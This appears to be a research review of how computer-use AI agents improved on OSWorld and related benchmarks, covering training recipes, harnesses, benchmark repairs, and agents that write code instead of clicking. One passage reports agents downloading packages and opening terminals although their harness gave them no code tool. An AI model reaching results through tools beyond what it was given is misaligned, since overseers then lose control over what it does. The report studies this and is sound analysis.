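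The measurement also requires repeated runs of the unchanged task, because agents often solve a task once and fail it the next time. If an agent solves a task on 80% of tries, it will succeed on one normal run and then fail on one changed run 16% of the time, even if the change has no effect. Rabanser and colleagues therefore ran each task five times. They score consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36.

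### From brittleness to shallowness

Sceptics usually observe that agents are brittle, meaning that small changes make them fail, and infer that their skill is shallow. This inference is sound only if the change leaves the task the same, nothing outside the agent's skill explains the failure, and anyone who really understands the task could cope with the change. If all three conditions hold, it follows that the agent's earlier success came from familiarity.

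It can be hard to decide whether a change leaves a task the same. Making a form's Submit button drift adds a test of reaction time for an agent that sees one screenshot every few seconds, even though most people would say it is still the same form.

The failure may also come from the harness. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The harness may never have captured the menu, even though the failure looks like a missing basic skill.

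The assumption that a skilled person would cope is the easiest to challenge, because people fail under some changes too. A fast typist copies the same text much more slowly on a keyboard with rearranged letters, but we don't conclude that they never knew how to type. Human skill also depends on familiar conditions, so it is more useful to compare how much performance people and agents lose under the same change and how quickly they adapt. The students scored 72% on OSWorld in programs new to them, which is a rough guide to how well people transfer their skills.

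Even when the argument is sound, it applies only to the kind of change tested, because an agent can be robust to one kind but not another. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with technical faults and altered data formats, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Their tests used general research questions and simulated customer service, so they don't show how agents handle a moved button.

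### What the sceptics said, and when

On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses. That summer, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (2025), he judged that he had been right so far. He argued that agents run on "mimicry" and "have no concept of what it means to delete a database", so they make occasional blunders that add up over many steps. He expected agents to become very useful eventually, but only with neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

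Marcus's evidence was mostly user complaints and high failure rates, including 70% on some tasks in a simulated company. This supports his claim that agents were unreliable in 2025 better than it supports his explanation, because a model with a poor harness could fail just as often. Later results give little reason to think neurosymbolic methods are necessary. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 73.0% on OSWorld 2.0 for Sai, which it describes as a neurosymbolic agent from Simular, and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the test's offline tasks. Marcus made a narrower complaint in a later post on X, citing a New York Times trial in which AI often did complex tasks well but could be unreliable in charge of an entire job.

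Yu Su, who studies agents at Ohio State University, gives a more specific reason for doubt in *Computer Use* (Su, 2025). The essay describes every website as a "micro-world" with its own names and rules. GitHub's issues are roughly Jira's tickets and Trello's cards, and some shops ask for an address before payment while others take payment first. Su doubts that a single model can capture all this variation, and asks whether training in simulated environments would carry over to real ones that differ from them. Su's group develops modular agents as an alternative. The essay cites success rates of 30 to 60% on academic tests. The best agents have since exceeded that range on OSWorld, but higher scores on the same tests don't show whether the training carries over.

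*OSExpert*, published in March 2026, offers more direct evidence. In its experiments, agents' success depended strongly on which interfaces they had seen in training and on the task's complexity. They also took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts, and extra steps did not close the performance gap. One would expect these results if the skill were shallow, but the tasks were complex as well as unfamiliar, so difficulty alone may explain part of the shortfall.

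Two well-known criticisms from 2025 draw more on everyday use. In June, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that computer-use agents "seem like a dead end". OpenAI's Operator had needed more than 30 minutes and several interventions to order 16 grocery items, a task he did by hand in less than four minutes. In October, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work" and "can't do computer use". He estimated that fixing their problems would take about a decade, though he called this an intuition. In the same interview, published as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he also said that agents handle situations unlike those on the internet poorly, which is close to saying that their skill is shallow.

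Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In February 2026, in a statement reproduced by Willison, he wrote that they "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". He did not extend this to computer use, so he was not retracting everything he said in October, but the change shows how quickly an informed judgment of agents can go out of date.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more measured claim. In *New Paper*, written in February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that nearly two years of rapid progress in capability had brought only modest gains in reliability. They acknowledge that they might be wrong: their measures involve some subjective choices, very high accuracy might make reliability matter less, and reliability could be improving quickly even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight-line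 projection would put agents at 100% reliability within three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The later version of Rabanser and colleagues' study added models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and still found small gains in reliability overall. But an unreliable skill isn't necessarily shallow, since a narrow, memorised routine could be more consistent than a flexible skill. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, and the researchers suggest that having several ways to solve a problem makes their results vary more from run to run.

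### Steelman Labs and the limits of larger models

*Computer use is far from solved*, a July 2026 essay by Steelman Labs, makes the fullest recent case against current computer-use agents. It argues that older tests inflated agents' scores because they mostly used static screens, clean text and a small set of possible actions. On harder tests, the best agents completed only 20.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam.

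The essay's main explanation is that agents "mostly avoid the interface", often by writing code, because they lack the reaction speed and motor control of an ordinary web user. Steelman Labs calls relying on larger models and more tokens "a dead end". It proposes a separate, fast model to control the mouse and keyboard while a large model plans. The company is developing such a model, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

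Both of the essay's headline scores are out of date. In September, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CUA-Recovery* that the best completion rates on public leaderboards were 44.3% for OSWorld 2.0 and 34.2% for Agents' Last Exam. The OSWorld 2.0 comparison is not exact, partly because Steel.dev's list includes a score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's modified version. But even Sai's lower completion rate of 28.25%, which Simular reported itself, is well above the essay's 20.6%.

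Larger models could therefore still raise scores, at least over those few months. Steelman Labs could be right about interfaces even so, because an agent can complete more tasks by getting better at avoiding interfaces. The essay's account of the older tests is less convincing, since nearly all the leading OSWorld entries work from screenshots alone.

*OSWorld 2.0*, the source of much of the essay's evidence, also explains the failures differently, attributing them mainly to dropped constraints, missed messages, skipped checks, and guesses where the agent should have asked the user. Faster clicking would do little to fix these problems. But only six of the 108 workflows involve a continuously changing screen, so the test is poorly suited to measuring slow reactions. Steelman Labs may have found a real weakness that accounts for only a few of the failures on this test.

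### The case that ability goes unused

Steelman Labs' proposed design assumes that a large model can plan the work if something else handles the mouse. This is close to a third view, that models already have much of the necessary ability but their surroundings or training keep them from using it. Mowshowitz took a similar position in his response to Karpathy's interview, writing that, especially outside coding, limited context and trouble with the details of computer use were "holding things back right now more than intelligence".

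Slowness is one possible obstacle. *OSWorld-Human* found that agents could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few, mostly because large models spent so long planning and reflecting. If the screen changes while the model is still reasoning, a sensible decision can produce a click in the wrong place. In such cases, a faster model with the same judgment would make fewer mistakes.

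The harness also affects how much of a model's ability gets used. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often affects performance more than the choice among similarly capable leading models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on OSWorld-Verified span nine points with no change to the model, which fits this argument. On OSWorld 2.0, batched actions raised Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate from 13.9% to 18.2%, but that is a gain of fewer than five tasks, and its partial score stayed at about 49%.

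*Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026) found the opposite on Agents' Last Exam. Changing the model moved the score by up to 18 points, while changing the harness moved it by only 5 or 6. The two findings are compatible if Huang and Sun's models differed widely in ability, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. But a harness effect of 5 or 6 points leaves most of the failures on that test unexplained.

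Adding more structure to a harness can also make an agent perform worse. *MAPLE* (2026) tested a memory of navigation rules for agents that operate phones. The rules helped smaller models, but they helped the strongest ones little and sometimes made them worse. *MAPLE* attributes this to the rules discouraging exploration, which stronger models tend to rely on when an interface is unclear. If this is right, the rules left some of these models' ability to recover from confusion unused.

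Training may suppress the same ability. Hu and colleagues compared seven existing training sets for computer-use agents. Four contained only error-free examples, and just one included corrections, each made immediately after an artificial mistake. A model trained on such data gets many examples of what to do next but few of someone noticing an earlier mistake. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) call the ability to recover "latent rather than absent" because explicit recovery instructions brought out much more of it. The seven training sets are public, however, and the largest developers may use quite different data.

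Supporters of this view need to say what would count as unused ability, or they can blame any failure on the harness. A strict test would leave the model unchanged and alter only its instructions, speed or harness. If performance then improves, the model already had the ability. Improvement after retraining is harder to interpret because the training may have taught the model something new. Hu and colleagues' retrained model also did better on tasks without an inherited error, which suggests it learned more than how to use a skill it already had.

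### What each view predicts

| | General skill | Shallow competence | Unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the gains | Better models improve even on unfamiliar software | Training on similar tasks brings gains that fade on unfamiliar software | Better harnesses bring large gains with the same model |
| Disturbances | Agents lose about as much as people do | Harmless but unfamiliar changes cause large losses | Losses shrink when agents see and act faster |
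| Long tasks | Completion falls gradually with length and improves with better models | Completion collapses when a workflow leaves familiar patterns | The same model finishes more with better memory and checking |
| Recovery | Agents notice and repair most of their mistakes unprompted | Agents recover poorly even when told about the mistake | Agents rarely recover unprompted but often do when told to |
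| Types of error | Mistakes resemble those of a capable newcomer | Agents repeat familiar routines where they no longer fit | Mistakes follow from old screenshots, lost notes or missed events |

Low completion rates on long tasks are consistent with all three views, so they do little to distinguish between them. Even an agent with a robust skill will often miss at least one of 27 requirements. Testing the same model with a better memory, or on a long workflow that contains only familiar steps, is more informative.

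Disturbances and mistakes offer sharper tests of whether an agent lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it. If a harmless pop-up ruins an agent's work, giving it more frequent screenshots can show whether it detected the pop-up too late. If an agent misses its own mistake, telling it that something is wrong can show whether it is able to fix it. In Bang and colleagues' experiments, explicit instructions to recover helped generalist models much more than open specialist models, so the generalists may have an ability to recover that they don't use, while the specialists may lack it.

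## What produced the gains

An agent's score can rise because its model learned more, because someone gave the same model more steps or a better harness, or because the test itself changed. All three happened between 2024 and 2026. To isolate one cause, researchers change it and hold the rest fixed. In an ablation, they remove one part of a system at a time and measure how much the score drops. Most published ablations of computer-use agents use open models that score well below the leaders, so outsiders understand the gains in the middle of the leaderboard better than those at the top.

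### How models learn to use a computer

Grounding data pairs a screenshot and a description of one element with that element's position, which teaches a model where to click but not when. Recorded human demonstrations also teach the order of actions. A person does a task while software saves every screenshot, click and keystroke, and the model learns to predict the person's next action. In July 2025, XLANG Lab credited large collections of these recordings for the success of UI-TARS and OpenCUA, then the strongest models with published technical details. It based this judgment on the developers' descriptions, without an ablation to test it.

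Recordings are slow to collect, and a model trained only to copy them gets no training on what follows its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times in a virtual machine, a program scores each final state, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a widely used method, gives each attempt an advantage of (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *r* is the attempt's reward and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

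Developers therefore look for tasks at the edge of what the model can do. For *Qwen-CUA* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team and XLANG Lab had their model try each candidate task eight times and kept those it solved at least once but not every time. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a related method that keeps adjusting how often each task comes up, so that practice stays at the model's current limit.

This practice requires many computers, because each attempt on a real desktop occupies a virtual machine. *MintAct* (2026) avoids this by using coding agents to write imitation phone and desktop environments that run without a virtual machine. Its training used about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 of these environments.

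### One recipe, stage by stage

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more detailed public recipes. The team, mainly at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, started with Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a general model that scored 41.0% on OSWorld-Verified, and raised its score to 56.7%.

The team first produced tens of thousands of tasks. They gave a language model a role, a skill and some files, and it wrote an instruction and a program to check the result. They ran each checker in a virtual machine and returned any error messages to the model until the code worked. A reference agent then attempted each task. Where the checker and a separate scoring model gave very different success rates for the agent, people inspected a sample.

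Training started with a "cold start" on about 1,000 good example runs. The agent then attempted the generated tasks many times, mostly those it solved only sometimes, and trained on its own successful runs after another model had masked the redundant steps. Next, the team compared failed runs with successful ones, found the step where they diverged, and trained the model to prefer the action that had worked. This stage also taught it to stop and reconsider after a mistake. Finally, the team repeated the training on successes and failures.

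The table shows how many percentage points each stage added on OSWorld-Verified for this model and for OpenCUA-72B, an open model already trained on human demonstrations.

| Stage | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Wider set of actions | +4.84 | Not needed |
| Cold start | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| Training on its own successes | +3.13 | +3.69 |
| Training on its failures | +3.21 | +3.02 |
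| Another round of both | +1.90 | +1.82 |
| Total | +15.70 | +10.67 |

The largest single gain came from giving the model more keyboard and mouse actions. Some spreadsheet tasks, for example, were effectively impossible without a way to hold Shift while clicking, which OpenCUA-72B already had. Practice on successes and failures accounted for slightly more than half of the 32-billion-parameter model's gain.

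Each figure measures what a stage added to the stages before it, so a different order could give different figures. Xue and colleagues also trained an early version of OpenCUA-72B only on successful runs, without a cold start or training on failures. It gained 2.61 points from 20,000 samples, 6.79 after a further round with 226,000, and 8.12 from a million. This suggests that enough training on successful runs can replace part of what the other stages contributed, although the returns were falling by the end.

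Better grounding doesn't explain the improvement. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests locating small elements, fell from 57.1% to 49.8% while its success on whole tasks rose. Its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, also fell by ten points. Xue and colleagues blame general training data that suited a different model, and OpenCUA-72B's grounding did improve slightly under the same recipe. A model can get much better at OSWorld while getting worse at other things, so a rising OSWorld score doesn't necessarily mean that its general ability is rising.

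The practice tasks also resembled the test. They covered common office software and browsers, ran on Ubuntu, and used a file format compatible with OSWorld. The team removed tasks that duplicated OSWorld's instructions, starting configurations or checkers, which guards against memorised answers. But an agent that has practised thousands of similar spreadsheet tasks may still rely on familiarity, so the 15.7-point gain is about as consistent with shallow skill as with general skill.

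### Practice on invented computers

Researchers at Microsoft Research and several universities trained agents in environments less like the tests. In *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they had the open model GLM-5.2 invent people with jobs, contacts and continuing projects, then build up each person's computer one day at a time. For each day, the model wrote a program that updated the person's files, websites and other services. They kept the result only if running the program twice produced the same state. By the last day, the computers held an average of about 50 local files and 172,000 database records.

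In one task, a technician is fitting out a display wall for a sports bar. The agent must check an old chat to confirm that the client has approved the order, combine three files to rank some surge protectors, put the best one in a shopping basket, write a note and message a colleague. Two of the products have identical listed specifications, and only the photographs show which one has the requested white body and digital display. Every task requires the graphical interface, a command line and separate services that the agent calls directly.

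Before accepting a task, the team had agents attempt it six times, three of them with a hint. At least one of the six attempts had to succeed, and at least one of the three without a hint had to fail. The checker had to report failure when run on the untouched computer, and its verdict on each attempt had to match those of two AI judges. Finally, the team told one judge that its verdict was wrong and rejected the task if the judge changed its verdict.

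These checks made a large difference in an ablation with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model's average score on four tests rose from 22.3% to 31.9% after training on example runs from fully checked tasks, but only to 22.6% when the team dropped the requirement that the judges agree. But more than half of the gain with full checks came from tasks of the same kind as the training tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the model trained with the full set of checks scored 17.2%, a point below where it had started. It did best on that test, at 24.1%, when the team left out the misleading-verdict check.

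The main experiment also used reinforcement learning. A run earned −1 if the agent issued an invalid action, 1 if it met every requirement, and otherwise up to 0.1 in proportion to the requirements met. An agent that met nine of ten requirements earned 0.09. This partial credit rewards a near miss more than a run that achieved nothing, but far less than a finished task.

Wang and colleagues trained two models on just 308 of these tasks, using example runs by GLM-5.2 for 100 and reinforcement learning for the other 208. Both models improved on all eight outside tests, none of which supplied training tasks. The larger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 33.2% to 49.2% on OSWorld-Verified, from 13.2% to 21.7% in partial score on OSWorld 2.0, and from 23.6% to 26.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The gains were smaller on the harder tests, but they are still better evidence of transferable skill than anything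 in the EvoCUA results.

It is less clear what the model learned. About half of the 16-point gain on OSWorld-Verified depended on the penalty for invalid actions, since the model reached only 40.8% without it. Some of the training may therefore have taught a capable model to give commands that its harness could carry out. The gain also fits the view that models have ability they don't use, because 308 training tasks seem too few to teach a model much about office software.

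Developers disagree about whether agents should practise in many simple environments or a few detailed ones. *Fara-1.5* (2026), from Microsoft, describes six detailed environments, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, and argues that shallow environments add little value however many runs they produce. *MintAct* takes the opposite approach, with thousands of lightweight environments, while Wang and colleagues lean towards detailed ones.

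Simulated computers also tend to be tidier than real ones. An earlier project, *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026), found that practice on simulated users' computers improved agents' performance on an outside productivity test. Its developers still wanted to add duplicate drafts, abandoned files and old downloads to make the computers more realistic.

### Practice at a larger scale, and stronger base models

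*Qwen-CUA* describes an agent built with resources closer to those of a large developer. Its developers had access to nearly 100,000 virtual processors and built about 40,000 tasks with automatic checks. People also recorded long pieces of work on the kind of desktop they use themselves and in professional software such as Blender, and a model then wrote plausible reasoning for each recorded step. Using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard, the resulting agent scored 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 73.3% for the general model Qwen3.7. On OSWorld 2.0, its completion rate was 18.5%, compared with 2.5% for Qwen3.7. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, also helped build the agent, which is one of the highest-scoring on the test.

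The final round of reinforcement learning contributed only a small part of this. It raised the score on a held-out mix of tasks from 73.4% to a peak of 77.0% after 800 updates, before the score slipped to 76.2% by the end of the run. This gain doesn't capture all of reinforcement learning's contribution, because the developers trained the model in several rounds and used each round's results to shape the demonstrations and tasks for the next. The model therefore already had some benefits of earlier practice when the last round began. The developers changed so much between rounds that they warn against reading their development curve as a controlled experiment.

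A better starting model can matter more than the training added afterwards. In Xue and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 5.9% on OSWorld-Verified, and Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, a newer model of the same size, scored 41.0% with the same limit of 100 steps. That 35-point difference is more than twice what the EvoCUA recipe later added. Some of it may come from training on computer use rather than from general intelligence, because a general model's training can include computer use.

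OpenAI's o3 offers cleaner evidence, because it had no special training for computer use. Its best score was 23.0%, compared with about 5% for the older GPT-4o. Better reasoning evidently helped, but o3 still scored far below models that had that training.

Increasing size alone has produced smaller gains in recent models. When the Qwen developers applied the same recipe to a model with over a trillion parameters instead of 397 billion, the OSWorld-Verified score rose from 86.2% to 87.6%. On OSWorld 2.0, the completion rate rose from 18.5% to 21.2%, or about three more workflows out of 108.

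How much a training method helps also depends on the model being trained. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that uses what happens on the screen after each action to guide learning. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it added 1.9 points on OSWorld-Verified for a general model and 4.1 points for EvoCUA-8B, a model of about the same size already trained for computer use.

### More steps, more thought and more attempts

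Letting an agent take more steps can raise its score as much as a full training recipe does. EvoCUA-32B gained 16.25 points when Xue and colleagues raised its limit from 15 steps to 50, slightly more than it had gained from all its training stages combined. The smaller EvoCUA model gained much less. The improvement slowed beyond 50 steps, which Xue and colleagues attribute to a shortage of longer runs in the training data.

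An agent that batches its actions can fill in a form in a single step, so a step limit constrains it much less than an agent that uses a step for every click. On OSWorld 2.0, Yutori lists Claude Opus 4.7 with single actions at a partial score of 20.3% under a limit of 150 steps and 49.1% under a limit of 500. GPT-5.5, which always batches its actions, rose only from 46.7% to 49.5% for the same increase.

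Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it acts. *Qwen-CUA* measured Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.0% on OSWorld-Verified when the model produced roughly 3,600 tokens per task and at 83.3% when it produced about 21,800. Producing six times as much text raised its score by 3.3 points. On short tasks, reasoning effort can decide which of two leading models ranks first, but it explains little of the rise in scores since 2024.

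Another option is to run a task several times and keep the best result. Something must pick that result without access to the test's own checker, usually another model that compares the attempts. The version of Agent S3 that chose among ten attempts scored 6.6 points higher than a version that made only one. The two versions may have used different models, so the gap is only a rough measure of what choosing adds.

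Choosing among several attempts helps only if at least one of them succeeds. On Wang and colleagues' own test tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% on a single attempt and 72.7% at least once in eight. Choosing among eight attempts could therefore add at most about 13 points on those tasks, and a real chooser would add less because it would sometimes pick a failed run. Running eight attempts would also cost eight times as much as running one.

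### What the harness adds

In mid-2025, a good harness could more than double a model's score. XLANG Lab measured 23.0% for o3 alone and 56.0% for o3 inside the Agent S2.5 harness. By the end of that year, the benefit had almost vanished for a stronger model. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66% both inside Agent S3, which comes from the same company as Agent S2.5, and inside Anthropic's own simpler harness. Models needed less help from a harness as they got better at finding buttons and planning across many screens.

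Harnesses still affect scores, partly because they can contain faults. According to Vellum, which cites Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic raised its published OSWorld-Verified score for Opus 4.7 to 82.8% after fixing a bug in the zoom tool and increasing the output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn. Tabbit (2026), a secondary source that marks its historical figures as unverified, gives the earlier score as 78.0%. If that is right, the same model gained 4.8 points from changes to the software around it. Anthropic made both changes before retesting, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

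Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, which is 5.4 points above Opus 4.7's original score but only 0.6 points above that model's score with the repaired harness. About nine-tenths of the apparent progress between the two models therefore came from the harness. Anthropic called Opus 4.8 a "modest but tangible improvement", and Steel.dev marks its score as not directly comparable with older entries.

Wang and colleagues added tools for the screen to OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, and ran several leading models in it. The table compares their results with scores from harnesses set up for OSWorld. Anthropic published the figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the figure for Opus 5 is the maintainers' own, as reproduced by Yutori.

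| Model | OSWorld-Verified, usual harness | OSWorld-Verified, OpenCode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 74.6% | 8.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 68.6% | 14.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 61.5% | 17.2 points |

All three models did worse in OpenCode, although it allowed them 256 steps and also gave them a command line. The two Claude models look equal in one column and six points apart in the other. Opus 5 may adapt better to an unfamiliar harness. But reasoning effort and step limits also differed between the columns, so the table doesn't isolate the harness's effect as cleanly as Anthropic's retest of Opus 4.7.

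### Repairs to the test

Some of the rise could come from repairs to OSWorld. The maintainers spent about two months making roughly 300 repairs to produce OSWorld-Verified. Websites had changed their layouts or begun to block automated visitors, and booking tasks had run out of available dates. In other tasks, the test software pressed keys to place the cursor before the document had finished loading, so the agent began from the wrong position. Some checkers rejected correct work, for instance because a currency column had dollar signs.

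For most faulty tasks, the team changed only the checker, to keep old and new scores as similar as possible. Many changes made tasks easier to pass. Document comparisons now gave partial credit, image comparisons ignored tiny differences, and checkers accepted several correct answers instead of one. Others could make a task harder, such as a new rule that the agent must use only GIMP's built-in features.

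If the old checkers wrongly failed every attempt at one task in ten, an agent that really completed 60% of tasks would have scored 54%, and fixing the checkers would have added six points without any change in the agent. Six points would be enough to change the ranking of the mid-2025 systems, but it is small compared with a rise from 12% to around 90%.

The closest available comparison suggests that the repairs had an even smaller effect. With 50 steps, OpenAI's Operator scored slightly higher on the original test than the company's related computer-use model did on the repaired one. This is only one pair of scores, from models that may not have been identical, so the result may not hold for every agent, but it makes it unlikely that the repairs produced most of the progress.

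### Dividing one gain between two causes

A small experiment in *OSWorld 2.0* shows how hard it is to assign credit for the gains. It tested Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, each with single actions and with batched actions, on the same tasks and with the same 500-step limit. The table gives the share of workflows each setup completed.

| | Single actions | Batched actions | Effect of batching |
|---|---|---|---|
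| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9% | 18.2% | +4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.5% | 20.6% | +2.1 points |
| Effect of the newer model | +4.6 points | +2.4 points | |

Going from the older model with single actions to the newer one with batched actions adds 6.7 points. Changing the model first adds 4.6 points, and batching then adds 2.1. Batching first adds 4.3 points, and changing the model then adds 2.4. Both ways of dividing the gain are correct, but adding the two effects measured from the starting point gives 8.9 points, 2.2 more than the actual improvement.

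The two changes probably overlap because they help with some of the same workflows. With single actions, Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps, so some of its runs must have come close to the limit, and batching let those runs do more before reaching it. Opus 4.8 averaged only 190 steps, so it needed batching less.

One way to divide the credit is to average each change's gain over both orders, a method known in game theory as the Shapley value. This gives 3.5 points to the model and 3.2 to batching. The split is fair in that neither change benefits from coming first, but it is a convention and doesn't show that batching always adds 3.2 points.

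The partial scores from the same runs show the opposite pattern. Opus 4.7 scored 49.1% with single actions and 48.9% with batching, while Opus 4.8 scored 49.3% with single actions and 54.8% with batching. Each change alone moved the score by only 0.2 points, but together they raised it by 5.7. On this measure, the gain can't usefully be divided between the model and batching, because it appeared only when the newer model could batch its actions.

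Each of the 108 workflows counts for a little under one percentage point, so the 2.1-point effect of batching on Opus 4.8 amounts to about two workflows. Another run could easily change that difference.

The parts of Wang and colleagues' training programme also made one another more effective. On OSWorld-Verified, removing the penalty for invalid actions lowered their larger model's score by 8.4 points, removing the example runs lowered it by 6.4, and removing credit for partly finished tasks lowered it by 4.9. These losses add up to 19.7 points, more than the 16.1 gained from the whole programme, because removing any one part also took away some of the benefit of the rest.

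For the same reason, nobody can say exactly how much of the rise from 12% to around 90% came from training, larger step budgets, better harnesses or repairs to the test. But larger step budgets can't explain most of the progress up to the autumn of 2025, because scores had risen about sevenfold even with the limit held at 15 steps. The corrections to Anthropic's harness added about five points, and the repairs to the test probably added no more than that. Training and stronger base models must account for most of the rest, although good harnesses were essential to the leading scores of mid-2025.

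### What developers leave unpublished

The evidence is thinnest for the best-known models. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.7 mentions two changes that could have helped with computer use. The model accepts images with more than three times as many pixels as earlier Claude models, which helps with crowded screens, and it thinks more on the later turns of a task at higher effort settings. But the announcement doesn't give separate results for each change.

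Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5's parameter count as undisclosed and couldn't confirm whether Anthropic's full test harness is available. Outsiders would also need to know how many practice tasks a developer used, which programs they covered and how closely they resembled OSWorld. Without those details, outsiders can't tell from a closed model's high score whether the developer taught it a broad skill or gave it a lot of practice on tasks like OSWorld's.

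Open recipes fill only part of the gap. Large developers may well use the same general methods, but probably in very different amounts, and a stage that adds three points to a model scoring 45% might add nothing to one scoring 80%. Open models also learn from other models. The example runs in Wang and colleagues' study came from GLM-5.2, which scored 62.5% on OSWorld-Verified in the same harness, so part of their model's improvement came from copying a stronger agent, which a developer at the frontier can't do.

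When developers release a model, they could also run its predecessor in the new harness with the same limits and publish both scores, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. This would make their gains much easier to interpret without revealing training secrets.

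## Clicking through an interface or writing code instead

Because OSWorld grades only the result, an agent can earn a high score for computer use with very few clicks.

### One spreadsheet task, done both ways

Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the agent must fill every blank cell in B1:E30 of a LibreOffice Calc spreadsheet with the value in the cell above it. To do this through the interface, the agent can drag from the filled cell above a gap to the end of the gap, then press Ctrl+D to copy the top value into the rest of the selection. It repeats this for each gap in the four columns and saves the file. If it drags one row too far, it overwrites an existing value.

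With code, the agent needs the interface only to find out which file is open. It then runs a short Python script, typically using openpyxl, a package for reading and writing spreadsheet files, to go down each column, copy the value above into any blank cell and save the result. The same script works for 30 rows or 30,000. But Calc still has the old version open, so a later save from that window could overwrite the changes unless the agent reloads the file first.

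### How much of OSWorld a script can do

One of Epoch AI's two reviewers went through every OSWorld task to see whether a terminal could replace the graphical interface, and the other checked a random sample. They found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in roughly another 30%. Some tasks explicitly ask for the terminal, such as one in which the user wants to use the command line to force a frozen word processor to quit. Others let the agent choose, such as installing a VS Code extension from a file, which takes either one command or a few steps through the program's menus.

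These figures describe what agents could do, but Epoch AI did not count how often they did it. It saw some agents download packages such as openpyxl even though their harness gave them no tool for running code. An agent with only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands, so a leaderboard entry without a code tool may still involve code.

Scripting alone can't explain the best scores, though. Suppose an agent passed all the tasks in both groups, 45% of the test, without using the interface. To score 85% overall, it would still have to pass about 73% of the remaining tasks, which depend mainly on the interface. If it failed any of the scriptable tasks, it would have to pass even more of the remaining ones.

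### Two models with opposite habits

*OSWorld 2.0* compares how four models approached its 108 long workflows. GPT-5.5 used 78% of its budget on code, files and APIs. Claude Opus 4.7 used about 37% on such programmatic work and another 37% on the graphical interface. The table instead counts runs by their main strategy.

| Main strategy | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
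|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, APIs or files | 71.3% | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% |
| Graphical interface | 4.6% | 26.9% | 13.9% | 11.1% |
| Both together | 20.4% | 47.2% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Mostly searching and retrying | 2.8% | 12.0% | 7.4% | 42.6% |

GPT-5.5 assigned these labels, including the ones for its own runs, and people then checked them. Each model attempted each task only once.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got almost the same results despite their opposite habits. GPT-5.5 completed 14 workflows and Opus 4.7 completed 15, and both had an average partial score of 49.5%. But Opus 4.7 had trouble reading or locating something on the screen in 46% of its runs, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5, which had fewer chances to misread the screen because it used the interface less. Running out of steps or time seriously limited Opus 4.7 in 26 runs and GPT-5.5 in only one. Even so, about 85% of each model's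 runs ended with some exact detail wrong, such as a value or a file format, so GPT-5.5's reliance on code did not make its finished work noticeably more accurate.

The models differ in ability as well as style, so this comparison can't show which style works better. *OSWorld 2.0* suggests that switching back and forth between styles causes failures, because MiniMax M3 switched the most and scored zero on 45% of the tasks. But a weaker model would probably switch more and fail more anyway, so the switching may not be what caused the failures.

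Testing one model with and without a command line is more informative, and *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did this. Its 184 tasks are for a personal assistant on a Linux desktop with 17 imitation web applications, which hold the emails, bank records and appointments of a fictional office manager. GPT-5.5 completed 23.9% of the tasks with only the mouse and keyboard and 29.3% when it also had a command line, a difference of ten tasks.

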